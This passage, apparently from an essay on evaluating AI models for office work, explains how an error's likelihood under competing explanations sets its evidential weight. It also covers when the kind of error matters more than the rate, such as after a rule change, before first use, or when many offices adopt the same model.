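Like a held-out score, an error should count for more when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. A mistyped digit is about equally likely whether or not the model understands the rule, so it is almost no evidence either way. If the model applies the rule correctly to 30 tea sets but gets it wrong whenever the teapot is blue, that is strong evidence that it hasn't learned a general rule, because colour should make no difference to a model that has.

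### When the kind of error matters

Comparing error rates and costs is enough if the test resembled the real work in everything that affects the cost. The test files must resemble next month's, the reviewers must be the people who will check the model's work, and the office must be able to afford the worst shared error. An office that handles the same few hundred products every month and has tried the model for a year under its usual review comes close to meeting these conditions, so it has little reason to ask whether the model's errors resemble a human expert's.

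The kind of error matters when one of these conditions fails. After a change in the rules, the old error rate no longer applies, and the office has to judge from the model's past errors whether the model detects such changes. Before the office first uses a model, it has not measured how many errors remain after review, so it needs to know which errors its reviewers are likely to miss. When fifty offices adopt the same model, the average error rate in one office does not measure the chance that all of them fail together. In each case the office could eventually measure the missing number, but it often has to decide before then.
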